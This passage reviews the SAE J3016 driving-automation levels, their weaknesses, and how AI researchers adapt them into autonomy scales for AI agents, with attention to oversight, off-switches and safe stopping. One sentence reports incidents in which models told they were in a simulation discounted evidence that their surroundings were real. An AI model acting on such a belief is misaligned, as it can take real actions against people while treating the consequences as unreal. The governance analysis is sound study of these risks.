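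J3016 had little direct part in misleading drivers. Tesla correctly told NHTSA that the system was Level 2, but sold it to customers under the name Autopilot. SAE can fairly say that it defined the driver's duty clearly and that its 2026 descriptors put "continual driver supervision" in the label itself. J3016's weakness is that it assigns this duty whether or not a person can perform it. A hands-free system with a gaze-tracking camera and a hands-on system with a crude steering-wheel sensor are both Level 2, and someone who stops watching the road after an hour of uneventful motorway driving still counts as the driver. Regulators who want drivers to be able to perform this role have to add their own rules on monitoring.

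### Taking over at Level 3

At Level 3, the driver may look away but must still be able to take the wheel. Thomas Sheridan, one of the two engineers behind the ten-level scale of 1978, criticized this arrangement with Toshiyuki Inagaki in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (2019). *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (Fernández Llorca, 2021) cites their paper for problems that the taxonomy leaves open: what a safe transition between levels requires, what should happen if the driver doesn't respond to the request to intervene, and how much risk is acceptable in the car's resulting state.

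Drivers vary widely in how quickly they take back control. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), put 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph, sometimes with a reading task, and asked them to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car at that speed travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

The drivers were free to take their time, so the slowest result doesn't mean that anyone would have crashed. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found a much shorter average of about 2.7 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet. The slower response matters because looking at a screen is one of the main reasons to want Level 3. A driver who has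 put a hand on the wheel also may not have understood the traffic yet.

Under J3016, a Level 3 system should keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert, and Drive Pilot allowed ten. Ten seconds would be more than enough for the average driver in Zhang's data, but the design has to work for slow drivers too. SAE replies that a Level 3 car may stop itself if nobody responds, but J3016 doesn't require this. The obvious fix is to require it, as the United Nations and China now do.

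This creates a problem for the taxonomy, because a reliable fallback is what separates Level 4 from Level 3. SAE doesn't count a Level 3 car's emergency stop as a reliable fallback, and stopping in a live motorway lane is a poor substitute for one. But the more safely regulators require Level 3 cars to stop, the more the difference between the levels comes down to what the manufacturer asks of the person in the driver's seat.

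### Level 2 by declaration

Because manufacturers assign the level, they can also gain from choosing a low one. California requires a company testing an automated driving system to get a permit, train its test drivers and report collisions and disengagements, but these rules don't apply to Level 2 features. In 2020 Tesla told the state that its city-street software was at Level 2 and would stay there on release. It then let ordinary customers try unfinished versions on public roads. *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021), by the law professor William Widen and the safety engineer Philip Koopman, argues that the software was really a prototype of a higher-level system and that the testing rules should apply.

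Under J3016, the level follows the design, so calling a Level 4 prototype Level 2 because someone is behind the wheel misapplies the standard. But it is hard to prove what the designer intended. Tesla said in its marketing that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which reads like a description of Level 4 or 5. California's motor vehicle department treated that sentence as false advertising because the cars could not make such trips. Under SAE's rule about design intent, the sentence could equally have been evidence that Tesla had declared the wrong level.

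Barbara Wendling, the former committee chair, expected liability to discourage companies from claiming Level 3 for a Level 2 product. But it does nothing to discourage them from claiming Level 2 for a Level 3 product, which keeps legal responsibility with the driver and lets the company avoid needing a permit. NHTSA's crash-reporting order reduces that advantage at the federal level because it also covers Level 2, but someone still has to challenge the company's account of its intentions.

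Even when a car's level is stated accurately, a buyer can't tell from it how safe the car is. Full Self-Driving may fail to detect the car ahead in low sun and still be a valid Level 2 feature. SAE says in the 2026 edition that the levels don't measure safety. That answers the complaint against SAE, but it doesn't help a buyer or a politician who takes a higher number to mean a better car.

### What the number leaves out

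Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, who study technology and society, objected to how the levels depict progress. In *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), they argued that a scale from human to machine hides how much a vehicle depends on things outside it, including maps, road markings, remote staff and the behaviour of other people. They thought policymakers should ask where a system works and what it needs to work there, instead of how close it is to full autonomy.

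A driverless taxi's level doesn't show how much human help it needs. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) lists the restrictions on the services it reviewed: limited districts, limited speeds, and people on board or at a remote desk to help. Kyle Vogt, then head of the taxi company Cruise, said in late 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. J3016 has terms for these conditions, including "operational design domain" for the district and "remote assistance" for the help from the desk. But a taxi that needs advice every few miles and one that needs it once a month are both at Level 4, and a company can quote that number without disclosing how often its taxis need help.

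Even specialists can leave out the operating domain when they describe a level. Dong and colleagues describe Level 4 as driving without supervision "under all conditions", which is closer to Level 5.

Fernández Llorca proposes simplifying the scheme by naming the person's role. People are drivers at Level 0, assisted drivers at Levels 1 and 2, backup drivers who assist the system at Level 3, and passengers at Levels 4 and 5. The human is fully responsible up to Level 2, shares responsibility at Level 3 and has none as a passenger. "Assisted driver" is much harder to misread than "partial automation", but the labels still don't indicate the system's domain or its safety, and national law often contradicts the proposed split of responsibility. Fernández Llorca considers the SAE levels "a very solid basis" and offers the labels as an improvement to them, not a replacement.

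### What an assurance standard asks for

SAE also writes standards quite different from J3016. Since 2019 its committee G-34 has worked on AI in aviation with Working Group 114 of EUROCAE, a European body that develops standards for aviation equipment. In 2021 the two groups published a statement of concerns about machine learning. Aviation engineers normally trace every piece of software back to a written requirement, but they can't do this with a neural network because it gets its behaviour from data.

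The groups' draft process standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) is meant to fill that gap for components that finish learning before they enter service. Developers would have to define the conditions the component must handle and show that their training and test data represent those conditions. They would then have to test the trained model on unseen data and check that the version running on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they tested.

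In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), Fateh Kaakai and colleagues took the operational design domain from J3016 and restated it in terms of data, so that engineers can specify which inputs a model should expect and what the aircraft should do about any others. SAE asks car manufacturers to state the domain, which in aviation would be only the first step.

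Aviation and driving automation also grade different things. Aviation's existing development standards require more evidence when a failure could have worse results, on a scale from A (catastrophe) to E (no effect on safety). On that principle, a Level 4 feature that parks a car at walking pace might need less evidence than a Level 2 feature that steers at motorway speed.

Such a standard takes years to write. ARP6983 was still in draft in 2025, six years after the committees began. Even after publication, it would not be an accepted route to certification until aviation regulators recognised it as a way of showing that an aircraft meets their rules.

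## AI autonomy scales built on the levels, and whether the comparison holds

AI researchers who borrow from J3016 usually keep its short series of numbered levels but change what the levels measure. Some scales rate how well a system performs compared with people, while others rate how much it does unsupervised or what the user still has to do. "Level 3" on one scale can therefore have little in common with "Level 3" on another.

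### Google DeepMind's percentiles

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out in *Position: Levels of AGI* to grade progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. An agreed set of levels had made it easier to discuss policy and progress in driving automation, and they wanted similar levels for AGI instead of a single endpoint.

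Their main scale compares a system's performance with that of people.

| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
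| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. A general system reaches a level if it meets the threshold on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues didn't say how many tasks count as "most", and they left the benchmark for others to build. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 at Level 1, "Emerging AGI", and wrote that no public system had reached Level 2. Those ratings are out of date, since all three systems have had several successors.

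Morris and colleagues' 2023 paper rates autonomy on a separate scale from capability. At Level 0 a person does everything. At Level 1 the AI is a tool for minor sub-tasks, at Level 2 a consultant that contributes when asked, and at Level 3 an equal collaborator. At Level 4 the AI leads the work while a person guides it, and at Level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent, which the paper listed as "not yet unlocked". Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose lower ones. For example, even when Level 5 cars are widely available, people may want a Level 0 car for teaching a learner or for the pleasure of driving.

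DeepMind's main scale uses percentiles to rate performance. J3016 has no counterpart to these, because a driving feature's SAE level doesn't depend on how well the feature performs.

### Six levels for any agent

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) stays closer to the original, adapting SAE's six levels to AI agents in general. These are systems that take sequences of actions towards a goal with limited step-by-step direction.

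| Level | What the system does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0: No autonomy | Acts only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1: Restricted | Performs a single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2: Partial | Performs a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3: Intermediate | Performs most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
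| A.4: High | Performs all tasks in certain circumstances | Keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold |
| A.5: Full | Performs all tasks | No oversight or control |

The adaptation loses J3016's sharpest distinction, because a Level 4 car must reach a safe state without help, whereas an A.4 agent can still rely on its principal outside its usual circumstances. The scale also lacks a definition of the task, which in J3016 comes before the levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at A.3, partly because people start and end its games, but they put Waymo's driverless taxis at A.4, although people decide where the taxis go. Under SAE's approach, starting a game would fall outside the task of playing it, and AlphaGo would belong at Level 4.

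They also warn that full autonomy is "not a desirable goal", because the principal loses control. They make an exception only for a system whose effects are wholly contained, whose capabilities are limited and which is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what people intend. J3016 doesn't need this warning, because a Level 5 car can only drive.

Because autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk, "Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance" adds scales for efficacy (how much the agent can change, and in what environment), goal complexity and generality. It rates Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a 2024 model, lower than a Waymo taxi on autonomy and efficacy but higher on generality.

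### One request at five levels

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade autonomy by the user's role, which makes their scale the closest to J3016 in approach. They define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user, and argue that developers can choose it separately from capability. To show this, they keep the model, its tools and the computer the same at every level, and give the agent the same request each time, which is to help the user understand generative AI's economic impact in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

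1. **Operator.** The user plans the research and the agent helps on demand. It suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits before dividing up the work. The user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any time.
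3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and carries out the research, but asks which strands of the literature to pursue and whether its sources look reliable. The user can comment, pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
4. **Approver.** The agent shows its plan without waiting for comments and picks its own datasets. It stops for a password, for example, or for approval of the report's format.
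5. **Observer.** The agent delivers a finished report with code and charts. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

Feng and colleagues think the risks of the top level may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They can imagine exceptions, such as a sealed test environment or material so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

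Shared terms can mislead anyone comparing the scales. On DeepMind's scale the "consultant" is the AI, at Level 2, but on Feng and colleagues' scale it is the user, at Level 3. At the top level, DeepMind's autonomous agent can recognize when to consult people, while Feng and colleagues' agent has no means of consulting them.

### Variants from 2026

ExxonMobil engineers Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) object that scales modelled on SAE's merge what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. Their paper, *Separating Capability from Permission*, uses two scales instead: C1 to C5 for capability and A1 to A5 for allowed autonomy. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and complete the whole job (C4), but runs under supervision (A3) because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another can carry out analytical tasks by itself (C3) but only advises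 oilfield engineers (A2), because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

The criticism applies more to the AI adaptations than to J3016, whose levels describe how driving duties are divided between the human and the system. But two scales would help with cars as well, because a carmaker that declared a highly capable prototype to be Level 2 would have to state both its capability and its level.

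*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft led by the AI benchmarking organisation MLCommons, adapts SAE's concepts most fully. Its tiers run from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without real-time approval. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure, and at T4 it falls back to a tested safe state. A profile states the agent's tier and operational design domain, much as SAE's usage specification does for a car. It also lists the actions the agent may and may not take and the controls around it, because an agent can do far more kinds of things than a car.

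### Who sets the level

SAE can let the manufacturer assign a level because one company designs the feature and writes the instructions. A bank may get its AI model from one supplier and its tools from another, then add its own passwords and approval rules. Any of these can change, and no single designer planned the whole system.

Hsu and colleagues therefore assign the tier to the deployment and give evidence of how people use the system priority over its settings. If reviewers at T2 approve everything by reflex, the system counts as T3. The evidence includes how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. A bank can also insert harmless but incorrect proposals to see how many the reviewers catch.

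This reverses SAE's rule that design intent sets the level, which keeps duties fixed whatever people do. With a measured tier, careless reviewers can move a system into a category nobody approved, so a bank would also need to record the intended tier and treat any gap between the two as a fault. In *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, an agent earns a level through tests on a class of task and loses it automatically if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade.

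Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with "assisted evaluations". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and is rated Level 5 if it reaches the pass mark. If it fails, a user joins in, at first only to approve or reject, and then more actively in each round until the agent passes. But the same agent could be rated Level 5 on easy tasks and Level 2 on hard ones, so the rating would depend partly on capability, which the scale was designed to exclude.

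The plan for certificates is sounder. A developer would submit evidence that an agent acts at a stated level and no higher, and an outside body would test the claim. Such a check is worth adding to AI scales, although J3016 has none.

### Keeping an agent inside its domain

A car's operational design domain consists largely of conditions that can be checked with sensors and maps, but an agent with a browser and a password can switch from one kind of work to another in seconds. Hsu and colleagues define an agent's domain by the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure, and list 52 candidate use cases in finance. An agent that leaves its domain should halt, refuse or pass the matter to a person. For instance, an agent built for market research should refuse to act on a margin call, a demand that an investor put up more money.

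That works for an agent with one job, but it is harder on company platforms where staff build agents for whatever they need, as 20,000 employees do at the bank BNY. Hsu and colleagues concede that such a platform's domain is "open by construction" and that a single profile for it would be too broad to mean anything. They would instead have the platform's software limit what any agent on it can do.

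The best answer from those who adapt the driving levels to AI is to enforce an agent's limits from outside the agent. An agent without the credentials to send money cannot send it, however it interprets its instructions. But such limits sometimes fail, and safety then depends on the agent noticing. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, models that had been told they were in a simulation discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A Level 4 car would make a similar mistake if it treated a public road as a test track because someone had told it so, though Anthropic does not make this comparison.

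Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, reaches a similar view from the Level 3 handover, where the car must detect in advance that it is about to meet conditions it can't handle. Tan considers this harder than driving competently in the conditions it can handle. So general-purpose agents can have bounded domains, but there is much less reason to rely on them to detect when they are about to leave those domains, as SAE expects of a Level 3 or 4 system.

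### What counts as stopping safely

Pulling a car onto the shoulder usually makes things safer, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

For software that rewrites itself, Tan's equivalent of the minimal risk condition is a tested version without AI that stays ready to take over. The worst outcome is then no worse than that version's, provided the switch is quick and reversible and does not corrupt data. Hsu and colleagues want evidence that a T4 agent can stop dangerous actions, limit the damage, preserve important data and undo changes. By contrast, the off-switch at Feng's top level ends all activity but leaves unfinished work as it is.

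Only some actions can be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorises it. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes partly on this basis. A draft is fully reversible, a hold on a bank card is partly reversible, and a completed payment is irreversible. At the far end of the classification are actions that multiply the agent's reach, such as creating more agents.

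Irreversible actions need a safeguard beforehand, such as a spending limit or a required approval. A car also has to avoid some mistakes in advance, since stopping cannot undo a collision. But SAE could define one kind of safe ending for every trip, while AI developers have to define one for each kind of action. Hsu and colleagues argue that where developers succeed, a T4 system may be safer than a T3 system that depends on an inattentive person.

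### Who picks the destination

SAE's definition of the driving task excludes choosing a destination, so even a Level 5 car goes where someone sends it. AI agents have more latitude. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability, describes how they form subgoals, choose tools and check intermediate results while pursuing a larger objective.

Tan defends the comparison by arguing that "the passenger still picks the destination". In Tan's view, people should decide what a system is for and what counts as correct, while the AI decides how to do it. A subgoal is then like a lane change, which SAE already includes in the driving task.

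The defence works when someone has stated the objective precisely. Feng's request is vaguer, because a report on economic impact could be about wages, productivity or company profits. At Level 3 the user comments on the plan before the agent settles its research questions, but at Level 5 the agent chooses them alone and so decides part of the objective itself.

In some scales, the AI also chooses its own goals at the higher levels. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts J3016 to systems that manage and analyse data. Its Level 4 agent looks for problems and opportunities without instructions, and its Level 5 agent invents new methods. J3016's higher levels automate more of the same task, whereas in *Data Agents* the task itself grows, so the scale is partly a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

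Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's remedy, grading goals separately, is better. An agent at the top of their goal-complexity scale can generate its own goals and interpret vague ones. But they give a Waymo taxi and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same rating because both handle many subgoals, even though a passenger gives the taxi an address and a user may give Claude only a loose description. A scale for who chooses the goal would have to leave out how difficult the goal is.

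### Lessons for AI governance

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that vehicle regulators tailor their guidance to the level of autonomy, and want oversight of AI to increase with autonomy too. An A.1 agent might need only periodic review, while an A.4 agent may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. They would also consider an agent's efficacy, goals and generality.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites J3016 as an example of how a scale can serve as a basis for regulation. It uses Feng's levels to sort agents by risk and puts every Level 5 agent in the highest tier. J3016 offers little support for that step, because SAE says its levels don't measure safety. ARC also scores agents on twelve other features, including reversibility and the number of systems an agent can reach. A high score on any of these puts an agent in the top tier,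 but a Level 5 agent stays there even if its other scores are low and it can act only inside a simulation.

Tan mainly warns that the middle of the scale is the most dangerous, and calls Level 2 the "worst" because people trust the system enough to stop watching it. The road evidence doesn't establish that ranking, since the Autopilot investigation produced no crash rates to compare across levels. The narrower warning that people stop watching a system they trust is better supported. Hsu and colleagues draw on decades of automation research to give the same warning about people who approve an AI agent's actions.

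In April 2026, American banking regulators issued guidance on managing model risk that excludes generative and agentic AI. Hsu and colleagues worry that a serious failure could come before banks and regulators share a vocabulary, and they expect that the response would then be blunt and hold back useful systems too.

In their workshop paper *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) propose an "autonomy scale" for AI agents to structure the legal debate over who is liable when one causes harm. They use Britain's Automated Vehicles Act as an illustration. The European think tank Interface published their policy brief based on the paper, in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute.

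The Act is a better model for this purpose than J3016 because it assigns responsibility for the driving. With an AI agent, the company that trained the model, the firm that gave the agent tools and passwords, and the person who made the request may all be different. The Act's licensed operator, who is responsible for trips with no user-in-charge, most resembles the firm that equips the agent. Hsu and colleagues already require every profile to name an accountable owner, but making that owner liable would take legislation.
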